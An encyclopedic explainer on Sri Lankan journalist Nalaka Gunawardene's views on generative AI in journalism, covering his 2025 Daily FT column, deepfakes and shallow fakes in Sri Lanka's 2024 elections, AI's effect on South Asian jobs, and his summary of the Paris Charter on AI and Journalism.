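# Nalaka Gunawardene on ChatGPT and generative AI in Sri Lanka

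## Who Gunawardene is and how he explains generative AI

Nalaka Gunawardene (born 1966) is a Sri Lankan science writer, journalist and media analyst who explains new technology to general readers in English and Sinhala. One of his subjects is generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that uses patterns learned from existing data to produce new text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions. He has spent decades watching how Sri Lanka's newspapers, broadcasters and governments react to new media, and he is more interested in what people do with the tools than in the engineering.

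Gunawardene began as a science journalist on Sri Lanka's English-language newspapers and worked with the science fiction author Arthur C. Clarke for 21 years. In 1996 he co-founded TVE Asia Pacific, a Colombo foundation that makes films about sustainable development. His Sinhala column in the Sunday newspaper Ravaya began in February 2011 and had reached number 373 by July 2018. He also wrote in English for Ceylon Today, and his *Into the Comet* (2014) includes that paper's coverage of a Sinhala science fiction film. He later wrote for the Sunday Morning, where he quoted from the interview that became his *Fake News in Indian General Election 2019*.

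Before ChatGPT, Gunawardene was already responding to public alarm about technology by asking for numbers, and he does the same with AI. In his 2018 keynote on social media, *Avoiding ‘Cyber Nanny State’*, he complained that Sri Lankans were arguing about abuses by a relatively small number of users and leaving out the benefits to everyone else. The government had blocked Facebook and Instagram for eight days that March, and he also warned that officials could stretch rules against online excesses to cover political criticism. In a Ravaya column that year, he disputed the belief that suicide was rising in Sri Lanka, a supposed rise that some people blamed on social media. Police had recorded 8,514 suicides in 1995 and 3,025 in 2016.

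### The Kathmandu talk and the column of May 2025

This account of Gunawardene's views on generative AI relies on one column, *Media’s AI use needs strong ethical framework and reality checks*, which he published in the Sri Lankan business newspaper Daily FT on 20 May 2025. No AI column or talk of his from 2023, 2024 or 2026 has turned up in either language. He writes columns regularly, so there may be others that are not online, but the one available shows his views only as of May 2025, and the field has changed a great deal since.

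The column expands on a talk he gave in Kathmandu on 4 May 2025, at a South Asian conference that UNESCO held for World Press Freedom Day. Gunawardene writes that a few dozen people attended, while The Himalayan Times (2025) reported over 100 from six countries. He sat on the opening panel and was asked to cover policy and regulation. According to LIRNEasia (2025), a digital policy think tank, the other speakers included its chief executive, Helani Galpaya, who joined online; the Indian journalist Pankaj Pachauri; and Santosh Sigdel of Digital Rights Nepal.

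At the conference, a United Nations representative called on governments to regulate AI in ways that protect press freedom, in a speech published by UN Nepal, and the president of the Federation of Nepali Journalists asked for laws written with the help of a wide range of stakeholders. Gunawardene also gives policymakers a role, but he spends more of his column on what journalists and media owners should fix themselves. He begins with a Colombo panel on AI in journalism, which Kandaramage had covered in *Experts unpack how AI is rewriting journalism’s future* (2025), and notes that Sri Lankan newsrooms were by then using AI mostly as an experiment.

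### How a chatbot produces text

Gunawardene does not go into the mechanism. What follows is general background and should not be read as his account.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers first split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of that text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole body of text. In an interview for SMU's *How ChatGPT is changing the way industries do business*, the communication scholar Tamas Makany put the scale of an early version at roughly half a trillion words and more than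 175 billion parameters.

A model at this stage only continues text. Developers train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers until it responds to questions helpfully. When someone types a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The name GPT partly describes this process. When Laksiri Fernando, writing in the Colombo Telegraph, asked ChatGPT what GPT stood for, it answered "Generative Pretrained Transformer". A transformer is the type of network the model uses.

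Fluent text can be false because the basic training rewards likely continuations, which are often true but need not be. Many writers would complete "The capital of Sri Lanka is" with Colombo, the largest city, though the official capital is Sri Jayawardenepura Kotte next door. A model that had learned only how such sentences usually end would also favour Colombo. Current chatbots generally get this well-known case right, and many can search the web before answering. Errors are more likely on subjects with little training text, such as a village council's budget or a minor official's date of birth, and the wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones. Makany holds that ChatGPT neither understands the facts it states nor cares whether they are true. People dispute whether it understands them, but fluent writing is not evidence of accuracy either way.

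### The AI that journalists already had

Gunawardene points out in the Daily FT that journalists have used AI for more than two decades, whether they knew it or not. His main example is Google, which he says began as a smarter search engine 26 years earlier, and he also cites the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. Services like these help people search, rank, analyse and interpret existing data. He calls generative AI the next generation. It also draws on existing data, but under human instruction it can create "wholly new content", which he calls synthetic content and contrasts with the authentic content that people make.

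The two-decade history is slightly overstated, since Siri and Alexa date from the 2010s and only search goes back that far. Whether Google's original method of ranking pages by the links between them counts as AI depends on how broadly the term is defined. The line between search and generative AI has also blurred, since search engines now write answers and chatbots now run searches. Still, the distinction matters to journalists. A search result leads to a published page, so a reporter can ask who published it and how they knew, but a generated paragraph may have no such page behind it. Gunawardene traces the problems with deepfakes and unlabelled images to this difference.

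The long history also matters to his argument because, if AI has been in newsrooms since about 2000, ChatGPT is a further step in a change already under way, and journalists have some experience to draw on.

### Against awe and dread

Gunawardene describes two common reactions to any new technology. Some people are so impressed by its abilities that they stop asking questions, and others think only of its worst possible uses. He draws on history to argue for a more measured response. New information and communication technologies have always brought both opportunities and difficulties. They have also put people out of work. The printing press took away medieval copyists' livelihoods, for example, but soon created new kinds of jobs. This century's technologies move faster, pose more complex problems and have more unintended consequences. He concludes that asking whether a technology is a boon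 or a bane no longer works, because today's technologies are both, and that policymakers should increase the benefits and reduce the risks.

Hardly anyone could object to Gunawardene's answer that AI is "both" a boon and a bane, and that is a weakness. The same is true of cars and antibiotics, and a minister can't tell from it whether AI's gains are ten times its harms or a tenth of them. His examples are more informative. AI can transcribe interviews, summarise documents, analyse data and translate, which leaves reporters more time for investigation. He writes that the same tools can amplify bias, make it easier to spy on journalists and their sources, and worsen online abuse, particularly of women journalists. Speech recognition is a fair illustration, though not one he uses, because software that transcribes a reporter's interview can transcribe a tapped phone call equally well. Banning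 such software would also take it away from reporters, so policy has to deal with who uses it and under what rules.

His point about speed is also in tension with his point about printing, though he does not address this. The copyists' story is reassuring only if new work arrives before the people who lost the old work run out of money, and a faster technology leaves less time for that.

Gunawardene illustrates the dread with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the 1932 novel that gave the conference its theme. He says that it takes place 500 years from now, "when human agency is all but lost to intelligent machines". The date is about right, since the story is set in 2540, but the characters have lost most of their agency to human rulers, the World Controllers, rather than to machines. The Controllers grow children in bottles to fit a caste, condition them as they sleep and hand out a pleasure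 drug called soma. One Controller explains that the state holds back thousands of labour-saving inventions because a trial of shorter working hours made people restless. The mistake doesn't weaken Gunawardene's argument, and the real plot would have supported it better. Huxley's dystopia results from decisions that people in power made about technology, which is a good reason to think that other decisions could avoid it.

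### The printing press and jobs in South Asia

The copyists are the only evidence on employment in his column. Five months after it appeared, World Bank economists published *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025), which has a chapter on AI and work in six South Asian countries and includes figures that can be used to test the comparison. According to Farzan's summary, *Sri Lanka Tops South Asia in AI Job Exposure* (2025), 22 percent of jobs in the region are exposed to AI, with Sri Lanka and Bhutan the most exposed and Nepal the least. The economists attribute Sri Lanka's position to its relatively skilled and educated workforce.

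A high national exposure figure means that AI bears on many people's work, for better or worse, and is not a forecast of layoffs. In slides that the World Bank (2025) issued with the report, an occupation counts as exposed if it scores above the median for all occupations on an index of AI's relevance to it. By this definition about half of all occupations are exposed, and the 22 percent reflects how few South Asians work in them. The economists then separate exposed jobs in which AI is likely to complement the worker from those in which it could replace the worker.

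Gunawardene is right that a technology can destroy and create work at once, as printing did. Ada Derana's *Sri Lanka leads South Asia in AI job growth* (2025) reports strong growth in the country's AI-related jobs alongside a mounting risk of displacement. AB magazine's *Sri Lanka's AI adoption challenge* reports that jobs requiring AI expertise pay about 30 percent more across South Asia.

The comparison does not match who is losing work in South Asia. The copyist was an established craftsman whose skill lost its market, but established workers in South Asia are doing well so far. The World Bank (2026) reports productivity gains for experienced workers and hiring losses for entry-level ones. In business process outsourcing, where firms handle office work for clients abroad, rapid adoption of AI came with a surge in exports and with job losses among younger workers of upper-middling skill.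 The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* likewise highlights losses among young, moderately educated people, especially in business services and information technology. Many of those who lose out are applicants whom nobody hired, and their losses are harder to see than those of an established worker like the copyist.

They are also entering a weak job market. The World Bank report estimates that since 2010 South Asia has created about 10 million jobs a year for about 16 million new entrants. *SL faces pressures from AI, trade protections* (Daily FT, 2025) reports that Jonah Rexer, a World Bank economist, told an audience in Sri Lanka that this imbalance and rapid technological change were together creating new vulnerabilities for the country. Gunawardene advises journalists to learn the tools and promises that those willing to do so will benefit. This is sensible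 advice for a reporter who has a job, but there is less evidence to support it as a policy. Retraining programmes have had mixed results, and social protection covers only 43 percent of South Asians if retraining fails.

The hiring results are regional and do not isolate Sri Lanka or its newsrooms, and effects may differ between countries. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026) describes a study of 135 countries by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that also expects uneven effects. The data in the South Asian report stop in September 2025, and the tools have improved a great deal since then. The happy ending of the printing story is still possible, but these findings suggest that Gunawardene's claim that it will come "soon" is the part that most needs evidence.

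### Creative work and education

Gunawardene says little about creative work, and only from the newsroom's perspective. He writes in the Daily FT that generative AI makes it much easier to visualise data and to produce customised images, audio and video, and that text tools can write grammatically correct paragraphs on a given topic within seconds. He also mentions music among the things the software can make. Although the copyists in his own example were skilled makers of beautiful things, he does not discuss what happens to the illustrators and composers who used to sell such work, or whether developers should pay for the material they train on. The column does not discuss education.

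## Synthetic content, deepfakes and shallow fakes

Gunawardene classifies content as synthetic or authentic only by who or what made it. In the Daily FT, he warns that each new version of generative AI tools makes the two harder to tell apart, so unlabelled synthetic content can often pass as authentic. He worries most about news photographs, audio and video, which audiences tend to treat as records of real events.

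The division is clear for a portrait of a person who never existed, but people and software both contribute to much newsroom material. Suppose a reporter interviews a farmer in Sinhala, writes the story and has ChatGPT translate it into English. The translation is synthetic under a strict reading of the definition, because the software chose every English word. But a person did the interview and can answer for the facts, which is usually what a reader cares about. Photographs are harder to classify. A phone that uses AI to brighten a dark street leaves the scene roughly as it was, while an editor who uses AI to add fifty people to a rally changes what the picture is evidence of. Gunawardene does not say how he would classify either photograph. A practical test is to ask which part of the item the audience relies on, and whether a person can vouch for that part. The translated interview passes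 if someone who reads both languages has checked it, but the altered rally photograph fails because no one can vouch for the crowd it shows.

"Authentic" is also a slightly unfortunate word because it suggests truth, while Gunawardene uses it to describe how content was made, not whether it deceives people. A columnist who invents a quotation has produced authentic content in his sense, and a chart that AI draws correctly from budget figures is synthetic.

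A deepfake is a convincing fake image or recording, usually made or altered with AI, that shows someone saying or doing something they did not. A shallow fake is also deceptive but is made with ordinary photo or video editing, for example by pasting a party's banner into an old picture of a crowd. Other writers define the terms differently. The Quint's *Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Row*, about videos that put an Indian actor's face on other women's bodies, uses "shallowfakes" for the less convincing face swaps. By that definition a clumsy AI video is a shallow fake, so anyone comparing counts has to check how each source defines the term.

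### Why he thinks deepfakes get too much attention

Sri Lanka elected a president in September 2024 and a parliament that November. Gunawardene writes that "we had expected to see lots of political deepfakes", but shallow fakes were more abundant and "arguably just as effective in misleading some voters". He told the Kathmandu conference that in many South Asian situations nobody needs an elaborate deepfake to mislead the public. Deepak Adhikari, an investigative journalist based in Kathmandu, agreed and said that people had hyped the fear of AI disinformation. Adhikari wanted to know how fabrications affect opinion and voting, whether or not they are made with AI. Gunawardene likewise asks readers to look beyond AI and consider how people find and react to information, offline as well as online, because most people do not live or vote "in a digital bubble alone".

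Gunawardene held much the same view before ChatGPT existed. In his Ravaya column of 29 July 2018, he wrote that blaming social media alone for false news misidentified the problem. He said the main spreaders were journalists with little or no professionalism and politicians who say whatever comes to mind. If Sri Lanka passed a law against fake news, he added, the first people charged would have to be some well-known members of both groups.

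One of his examples was a supposed crime wave, although police figures showed robberies falling from 4,017 in 2015 to 3,366 in 2017, and house-breaking from 12,707 to 8,913. Another was the "electric chair" in The Hague, from which the president and the prime minister had both publicly promised to save Sri Lanka's soldiers. The International Criminal Court has no electric chair and cannot impose a death sentence. When Gunawardene asked a young newspaper journalist why he had repeated the story, the journalist privately admitted that he knew it was false but had gone along with it because most people believed it.

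The electric chair falsehood supports Gunawardene's position better than anything in the 2025 column. Two national leaders and a compliant press spread it for years without doctoring any images. He also argued in 2018 that false news is very hard to control in a country where people assume the government lies to them, and detection software does nothing to reduce that distrust.

### The "Dwaraka" video

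Gunawardene calls a November 2023 video perhaps the best-known deepfake concerning Sri Lanka, but it probably was not a deepfake. In the video, a woman speaks for 12 minutes as Dwaraka, the daughter of Velupillai Prabhakaran. Prabhakaran led the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), the separatist force that the Sri Lankan army defeated in 2009. The government says he and his family died in the last days of the war.

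According to Gunawardene, intelligence agencies in India and Sri Lanka said that the video was a deepfake. A week before it appeared, Samaraweera (2023), in *National Security*, described media reports that someone was preparing an AI-generated clip for 27 November, when the LTTE's supporters remember its dead. The Defence Ministry's spokesman had no official information and was relying on the same reports. After the video appeared, The Diplomat's *Are Pro-LTTE Elements Trying to Revive the Eelam Movement?* (2023) called it a deepfake and quoted security analysts on its purpose, but cited no technical examination.

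DT Next's *Woman not Dwaraka but imposter based in Switzerland, claim sleuths* reports that intelligence officials at first believed the AI theory but dropped it. Within days, sources told the Chennai newspaper that the speaker was a live impostor who lived in Switzerland. The Swiss public broadcaster SRF then used AI to compare the video with a photograph of a Tamil woman whom others accused of collecting money under false pretences. Swissinfo's *Dead Tamil Tigers chief at centre of Swiss donation scandal* reports that SRF concluded she was most probably the speaker. Several Tamils who said she had cheated them also recognised her, and a man who had given money for the supposedly living Prabhakaran put his loss at 380,000 Swiss francs. She denies all of the allegations, including that she is the woman in the video.

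Daily FT, Gunawardene's own newspaper, had reported that the video showed an impostor 17 months before his column. Its article *How the overseas LTTE raised funds from the Tamil diaspora* (2023) describes the affair as a Swiss scam to revive donations. A face match cannot rule out digital retouching, but a real woman in front of a camera is enough to explain the video. He could have used a later clip of Prabhakaran himself, clean-shaven and aged, as an example of an actual deepfake. DT Next's *Now, pro-LTTE group circulates deepfake video of slain leader Prabhakaran* identifies that clip as AI-generated and contrasts it with the earlier impersonation.

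The error supports his argument. If the impostor account is right, the country's most famous deepfake was a person pretending to be someone else, which is an old kind of fraud. In that case, some reporters and officials had been told to expect AI and thought they saw it.

### The picture of Trump as pope

On the weekend of the Kathmandu conference, Donald Trump posted an AI-generated picture of himself in papal dress. Gunawardene repeats his fellow panellist Pankaj Pachauri's remark that millions of naive young social media users in India believed Trump had succeeded Pope Francis. The number is doubtful, since Gunawardene offers no survey or other data to support it.

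Views and shares would not show how many people believed the picture, because people also share a joke when they get it. Someone would have to ask a sample of users what they had believed. India has several hundred million social media users, so a few million believers would be around one in a hundred. That is possible, but the only evidence is one panellist's impression, and in 2018 Gunawardene criticised others for drawing conclusions about crime from impressions. If even a few people believed it, the picture is a good example of deception by a spoof.

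### Evidence from the 2024 elections

Gunawardene's claim that shallow fakes were more common than deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns rests on his own observation, as no count comparing the two has been found. Other researchers' findings are mostly consistent with his claim, with some gaps.

Two months before the presidential election, Merl Chandana, who leads LIRNEasia's work on data and algorithms, told the Sunday Times that AI-written Sinhala was too weak to worry about, but that fake audio was a concern. In LIRNEasia's *How will AI shape the upcoming presidential election in Sri Lanka?* (2024), he explained that someone could take 15 minutes of a candidate's speech, train software to copy the voice and release a fake recording on WhatsApp, where its origin is hard to trace. This had been a problem in recent Indian and Pakistani elections, but nobody had observed it in Sri Lanka.

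Chandana was describing what someone could do, so a quiet election does not prove him wrong. Gunawardene's comparison also has a weakness, because monitors can see a doctored picture on a public Facebook page but very little of what circulates in private WhatsApp groups. Any count would therefore tend to miss the kind of deepfake Chandana feared most.

LIRNEasia's *Election Misinformation in Sri Lanka* (2024) also examines who spreads election falsehoods. The researchers reviewed the country's politics and legal safeguards and did a case study of Hashtag Generation, a non-profit that countered misinformation in the 2019 presidential and 2020 parliamentary elections. They describe a misinformation industry of parties, candidates, mainstream media and hired operatives. They sort its falsehoods into five forms by subject, such as a rival candidate or a government institution, not by technology.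 These findings support Gunawardene's wish to look at the whole information system, including the press. The researchers wrote the study before the 2024 presidential election, so it cannot show which fakes were more common that year.

Sanjana Hattotuwa, a Sri Lankan disinformation researcher, gives the most detailed account of the 2024 campaigns in an interview with Samaraweera (2026), *Elections and info disorders*. Hattotuwa says that campaigns took over Facebook pages with large audiences for gossip, jokes or entertainment and used them to publish identical political posts at the same time. Because the campaigns paid the pages' administrators in cash, Facebook treated the posts as ordinary ones and left them out of its public ad library, where regulators look for campaign spending. A text-message campaign also reached all 27.6 million registered mobile numbers without their owners' consent.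 Forgers circulated professional-looking graphics of invented postal-vote results, which reached far more people than the fact-checkers' corrections did.

Hattotuwa does not mention deepfakes in the interview, which is surprising for a specialist describing the main threats to an election. The invented postal results fit Gunawardene's category of shallow fakes well. But Hattotuwa goes further than Gunawardene, arguing that modern campaigns often don't need falsehoods because selective and emotional material works as well and gives fact-checkers nothing to correct. On his view, a complete count of deepfakes and shallow fakes would still miss most of the manipulation.

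In March 2026 the Colombo think tank Factum released *Sri Lanka’s Elections in a Machine-Mediated Age* (2026), a study by its partner Democracy Reporting International. According to Daily FT's *New study warns of moderate to high AI-driven risks to electoral integrity* (2026), it also found that documented cases of AI misuse remained limited, though some deepfakes and synthetic campaign materials had appeared in recent elections. The study rates the risk from weak regulation as high, the risks in media and society as moderate to high, and the risk in politics as moderate but rising. These ratings are judgements about what could happen and come without a count of cases. The findings fit Gunawardene's description of 2024 but are less reassuring about the next election.

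The pattern extended beyond Sri Lanka. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a paper from the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, concludes that the "deepfake election" many people feared in 2024 and 2025 did not happen anywhere on the expected scale, although shallow and synthetic fakes together continued to erode public trust.

Gunawardene is therefore probably right that shallow fakes were more common, at least in public. Whether they were "just as effective" is unknown, because none of this work measures who saw each fake and whether it changed their vote. The result of the presidential election is a reason for caution about all such claims. The winner, Anura Kumara Dissanayake, was a challenger whose Facebook posts, by Hattotuwa's figures, drew five times as many shares as those of the incumbent and the main opposition candidate combined. Hattotuwa attributes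 this to real grassroots support.

### Harassment and fraud

The biggest problem with Gunawardene's argument is that looking at elections misses much of the damage deepfakes do. A sexual deepfake can wreck a woman's career even if most people who see it suspect it is fake, whereas a political fake has to persuade many voters before it matters.

In *Deepfakes, disinformation, and defiance*, Thotawatte (2025) describes a 23-year-old woman who had just entered Sri Lankan politics when her boyfriend, after a quarrel, uploaded an AI-generated explicit photograph of her. Family and friends urged her to leave politics. A colleague, Kanishta Michael, helped persuade her parents that she should stay and reported the image to Facebook. Neither the woman nor her family made a legal complaint, so her case is unlikely to appear in official figures.

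The official figures don't show how common such cases are. Police recorded 182 reports of digital sexual harassment of women in 2021, 625 in 2024 and 365 in the first five months of 2025, or about 876 over the full year at the same rate. The category covers deepfakes, but also unwanted sexual messages, stalking, blackmail and the sharing of real intimate pictures. Police don't count AI cases separately, so the share of the increase due to AI, if any, is unknown, and some of the increase may reflect a greater willingness to report. Sri Lanka's computer emergency team logged 771 harassment cases involving women by August 2025 and does not track AI-driven attacks either.

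A good deal of this abuse needs no AI. Trolls attacked Dumali Shashikala Dayaratne, who entered local politics at 24, with her own old photographs, some from her school days. Gunawardene could fairly cite this as further support for his point. But Hattotuwa, whose account of the elections supports him well, told Thotawatte that AI has made abusive material about women more realistic and easier to produce in quantity. Work that once took skill or expensive software is now quick. Gunawardene has himself warned about online abuse, but he leaves that warning out of his discussion of deepfakes, where it would have complicated the conclusion.

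Fraud is a harder case for Gunawardene's argument, because ordinary editing is a poor substitute for AI there. On 7 March 2025, two months before his column, the central bank warned the public about AI-generated videos in which its governor, Nandalal Weerasinghe, seemed to endorse investments with "extraordinary financial returns", according to Central Banking's *Sri Lanka’s governor is latest to feature in deepfake scam*. That June, a similar video seemed to show President Dissanayake promoting a supposed government investment plan. The entry in AI Incident Database's *Government of Sri Lanka* describes altered television footage, apparently with a cloned voice speaking English, and a fake news article in the style of the Daily Mirror. Basic editing software is enough to forge the article, but without AI it is much harder to make the president recommend the scheme in a voice that sounds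 like his.

These cases show that deepfakes were doing harm in Sri Lanka even while the elections were relatively free of them, but they don't show how much harm. For *Deepfakes in the Global South*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with 49 journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers and others from Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. They argue that existing safety systems, which companies designed mainly for richer countries, are poorly equipped to deal with deepfake harms in the region. Workshops like these can show what people experience and fear, but not how common the harms are.

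### Better tools since May 2025

Gunawardene's comparison depended partly on the effort involved. In 2024 a convincing deepfake took more work than a doctored photograph, so a campaign in a hurry had good reason to choose the photograph. That difference has since shrunk. CIVICUS highlights the version of OpenAI's video generator Sora introduced in October 2025, whose output lacks many of the flaws that used to give fakes away. Once anyone can produce a realistic scene by typing a sentence, AI becomes the ordinary way to make a quick fake, and "shallow" no longer usefully describes the method.

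Bangladesh's election of 12 February 2026 suggests that this has begun. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) reports on a study that found 72 cases since December in which AI-manipulated content, designed to shape the result, gained significant momentum online. Amid arguments over who was behind a shooting in Dhaka, a photograph spread of the alleged gunman sitting with another man. The fact-checking group FactWatch found that AI had generated the photograph.

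The count of 72 AI cases in Bangladesh in under three months suggests that fears of AI disinformation in South Asia are not simply hype. The study counted only AI cases, so it does not show that deepfakes outnumbered shallow fakes, nor does it show that they changed any votes. Sri Lanka may also differ from Bangladesh. Still, Gunawardene's observation about 2024 is now a weak guide to what Sri Lankans should expect at their next national election. His advice to study the whole information system remains more useful, because even a cheap fake still needs someone to spread it and an audience ready to believe it.

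## What he asks of newsrooms that use AI

Gunawardene wants journalists to hand the tedious parts of their work to AI, such as transcription, summaries, data analysis and translation. In his Daily FT column he adds fact-checking, and notes that newsrooms abroad also use AI to package and personalise news.

Fact-checking differs from the other items on the list because a chatbot produces its verdict on a claim in the same way as any other text, so the verdict needs checking too. The software can still help by finding the speech that a politician misquoted, if someone then reads the speech. Even a transcript can mislead if it drops one "not" from a minister's answer. Gunawardene warns that AI translation is imperfect for some languages but gives no such warning about fact-checking. Sri Lanka's media minister was similarly hopeful about AI and verification at a Colombo media festival in July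 2026. According to Daily FT's *SLIMFA MediaFest 2026 calls for trust-first journalism as AI reshapes news landscape* (2026), the Indian news agency editor Smita Prakash told the same audience to "trust, but verify".

The harms he sets against these uses include surveillance, bias and online abuse. He presents surveillance as something outsiders do to the press, but a newsroom can also expose its own sources. A reporter who uploads a whistleblower's interview to an online transcription service gives a company a copy of it. That is a serious risk in Sri Lanka, which, according to the Ministry of Mass Media's *National Media Policy of Sri Lanka* (2025), has no comprehensive whistleblower law. Gunawardene sat on the committee that wrote this draft policy. It is the closest thing to a later statement of his views, though it may not reflect his own opinion.

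### What newsrooms were doing in 2025 and 2026

Kalindu Karunaratne, who manages current affairs at the channel TV Derana, told the April 2025 Media Festival panel that some Sri Lankan outlets were trying AI for transcription and summaries. Kandaramage reported that Karunaratne wanted clear guidelines and specialised training before the experiments went much further. Gunawardene attributes the early adoption to digital start-ups and to younger staff at older media companies, and if he is right, the heaviest users of the tools often don't set the rules.

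Another panellist, Romesh Ranawana of the telecoms company Dialog Axiata, acknowledged that AI could make reporting more uniform and less investigative. Gunawardene hopes reporters will instead use the time it saves them on transcripts to investigate. The outcome depends largely on media owners, who could also use that time to demand more stories or employ fewer reporters.

Training has expanded since then. According to the Daily Mirror's *SLPI strengthens digital journalism with AI and data-driven training initiatives* (2026), the Sri Lanka Press Institute held a workshop on AI in newsrooms for senior Sinhala, Tamil and English journalists in March 2026, and another in April on finding, verifying and analysing data for reporting, partly with AI tools. At a July event described in the institute's *Panel Discussion* (2026), digital managers from two newspaper groups and the radio station Neth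 FM discussed practical uses and language problems. The Daily Mirror reported that more than 150 journalists in Colombo, in a separate programme, learned to identify AI-generated misinformation and studied what the law permits during elections.

These events show that editors are interested in AI, but workshop attendance is a poor measure of how people use it at work. No figures were found on how many Sri Lankan newsrooms use AI or what they use it for.

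### Ethics before tools

Above all, Gunawardene wants South Asian media to "get their houses in order" before AI overwhelms them. He argues that AI adds new ethical problems to old ones. Some journalists and editors do not know how to handle an ethical dilemma in any medium. Some media companies refuse to answer to their audiences or to regulators, and call any attempt to make them do so censorship. Others follow the letter of the rules but ignore their purpose. He writes that local examples abound, but names none. He recommends practices that predate computers: verifying all information, staying independent, being impartial and accepting accountability.

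An appendix on codes of ethics in the draft media policy gives some of the missing detail. Sri Lankan radio and television have no common code, and among private broadcasters only the company that owns Neth FM has published one. The Editors' Guild has a code for newspapers, but the voluntary commission that applies it cannot enforce its rulings. Only a few news websites have adopted the code that web journalists wrote in 2018. A station with no public procedure for correcting mistakes will struggle to keep a promise to correct those made by its software.

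One objection is that newsrooms already use AI and cannot wait for the whole industry to reform. Gunawardene does not tell them to stop, but "before" implies that reform should come first, and some of the failings he describes are decades old. Some can be fixed sooner than others. An editor can decide this week that nobody publishes an AI translation until a bilingual colleague has read it, but freeing the state broadcasters from political control, which the draft policy also recommends, needs new legislation. It would make little sense to delay the translation rule until parliament acts. His argument holds up better as a warning that rules about AI will work only as well as a newsroom's ordinary habits of checking and correcting.

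South Asian Women in Media – Sri Lanka, an association of women journalists, has tried to improve both at once. It commissioned the disinformation researcher Sanjana Hattotuwa to write AI guidelines as an annex that extends the Editors' Guild code to broadcast and online media. In 2026 the association gave the draft to the deputy media minister and discussed it with several media companies, according to Frontpage's *SAWM-SL presents draft AI ethics guidelines for media to Deputy Minister* (2026). Daily FT's *SAWM* (2026) reports that the draft makes human editors responsible for the final product and requires them to treat all AI output as unverified, with stricter checks in Sinhala and Tamil. The requirement to treat AI output as unverified fills the gap in Gunawardene's endorsement of AI fact-checking.

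### The Paris Charter

Gunawardene recommends the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, whose ten principles he says "can be summed up in four points". A 32-member committee led by Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, wrote the charter in 2023, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders coordinated the work. The table compares Gunawardene's four points with the charter's full text, which appears in BAJ's *A charter on the use of artificial intelligence was created in Paris*.

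| Paris Charter principle | Place in Gunawardene's four points |
|---|---|
| 1. Journalism ethics guide the use of technology | Included |
| 2. Human decisions remain central | Included, in a stricter form |
| 3. AI systems undergo independent evaluation before use | Omitted |
| 4. Outlets are accountable for everything they publish | Omitted |
| 5. Outlets disclose significant uses of AI and keep a public record of their systems | Omitted |
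| 6. Outlets ensure that content has a traceable origin | Omitted |
| 7. Journalism separates authentic from synthetic content | Included, without the advice against imitating real people |
| 8. Automated personalisation respects diversity and accuracy | Omitted |
| 9. Journalists take part in governing AI | Included |
| 10. AI companies credit and pay for the journalism they use | Included only as a call to defend journalism's viability |

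Gunawardene presents four points as a summary of the Charter, but they leave out half of it, probably because of where they came from. MediaPost's *Reporters Without Borders Issues Charter On AI And Journalism* lists four principles in nearly the same words, but as examples from the ten. Some of the omissions matter little, since he calls for transparency and accountability elsewhere in the column. But the four points don't include telling readers when a story relied on AI or keeping a list of the systems in use.

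He also goes further than the Charter's second principle, which requires human decision-making to remain "central", because he wants humans to make all editorial decisions. Taken literally, that would rule out software that chooses which stories each reader sees first, which the eighth principle permits under conditions.

The third principle is the most disputed. The publishers' association WAN-IFRA (2023) helped to draft the Charter but declined to endorse it, calling prior independent evaluation unrealistic. It argued that AI changes too fast and that publishers should choose their own tools because they are legally responsible for what they print. The practical objection is strong for a small Sinhala newsroom that uses ChatGPT, because somebody would have to repeat the evaluation whenever OpenAI replaced the model. The legal argument is weaker, because a publisher can be liable for a tool's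 errors and still know too little about the tool to predict them. Gunawardene does not mention the dispute, although it concerns the media managers he wants in charge.

The tenth principle raises a legal problem in Sri Lanka, because a newsroom can charge AI companies for its articles only if it has rights in them. Hemaratne (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Industries* that the country's 2003 copyright law needs reform to deal with AI-generated news.

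### Who should write the rules

Gunawardene says South Asian media can adopt the Charter, adapt it to the region or write their own, as long as journalists and media managers lead the work, "not theory-laden media academics!" He gives no reasons, but his impatience with academics dates back to at least 2018, when he asked why Sri Lankan communications researchers treated gossip with contempt even though studies abroad had found that it helps groups enforce social norms.

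A reasonable case for his view is that working editors know what a reporter can check ten minutes before a deadline, and that people tend to follow rules they helped write. But media managers run the companies he accuses of dodging accountability, and they have an interest in weak rules. Outsiders can ask for things managers would rather leave out, such as the public record of AI systems. A journalists' association and a researcher produced the Hattotuwa guidelines after consultations with media companies, which seems better than leaving the work to managers or outsiders alone. The committee behind the draft media policy was also mixed, with Gunawardene serving alongside university lecturers.

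### Rupavahini's AI newsreaders

The Charter was six months old when Rupavahini, Sri Lanka's state television broadcaster, put AI copies of two of its best-known newsreaders on air. Gunawardene's column does not mention the broadcast, so any conclusions drawn by applying his four points to it are not his.

On Sunday 5 May 2024, the 8 p.m. news opened with what appeared to be Chaminda Gunaratne and Nishadi Bandaranaike reading in their usual style. Illankoon (2024) writes in *Rupavahini’s AI newscast, a pioneering effort* that news reports revealed the use of AI the next day. Illankoon mentions no announcement or on-screen label during the bulletin, though there may have been one. It is also unclear how much of the bulletin used AI. Illankoon describes an AI news broadcast, while ABU's *Sri Lanka’s SLRC introduces AI news anchors for the first time* describes AI copies of the newsreaders presenting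 one feature story within the bulletin. If ABU's account is correct, viewers may have seen the real newsreaders and their copies on the same night.

People made all the decisions that the two accounts describe. The producer, Gamini Bandara Manikdiwela, built the segment using what he had learned on a scholarship programme in Dubai. The news director, Indika Marasinghe, said the chairman, Prasad Samarasinghe, had encouraged staff to attempt a news broadcast after an earlier AI programme about auspicious times for the Sinhala and Tamil New Year. Neither account identifies who wrote or approved the script, but nothing in them suggests that software chose the stories. On this evidence, Rupavahini followed Gunawardene's point about human decisions.

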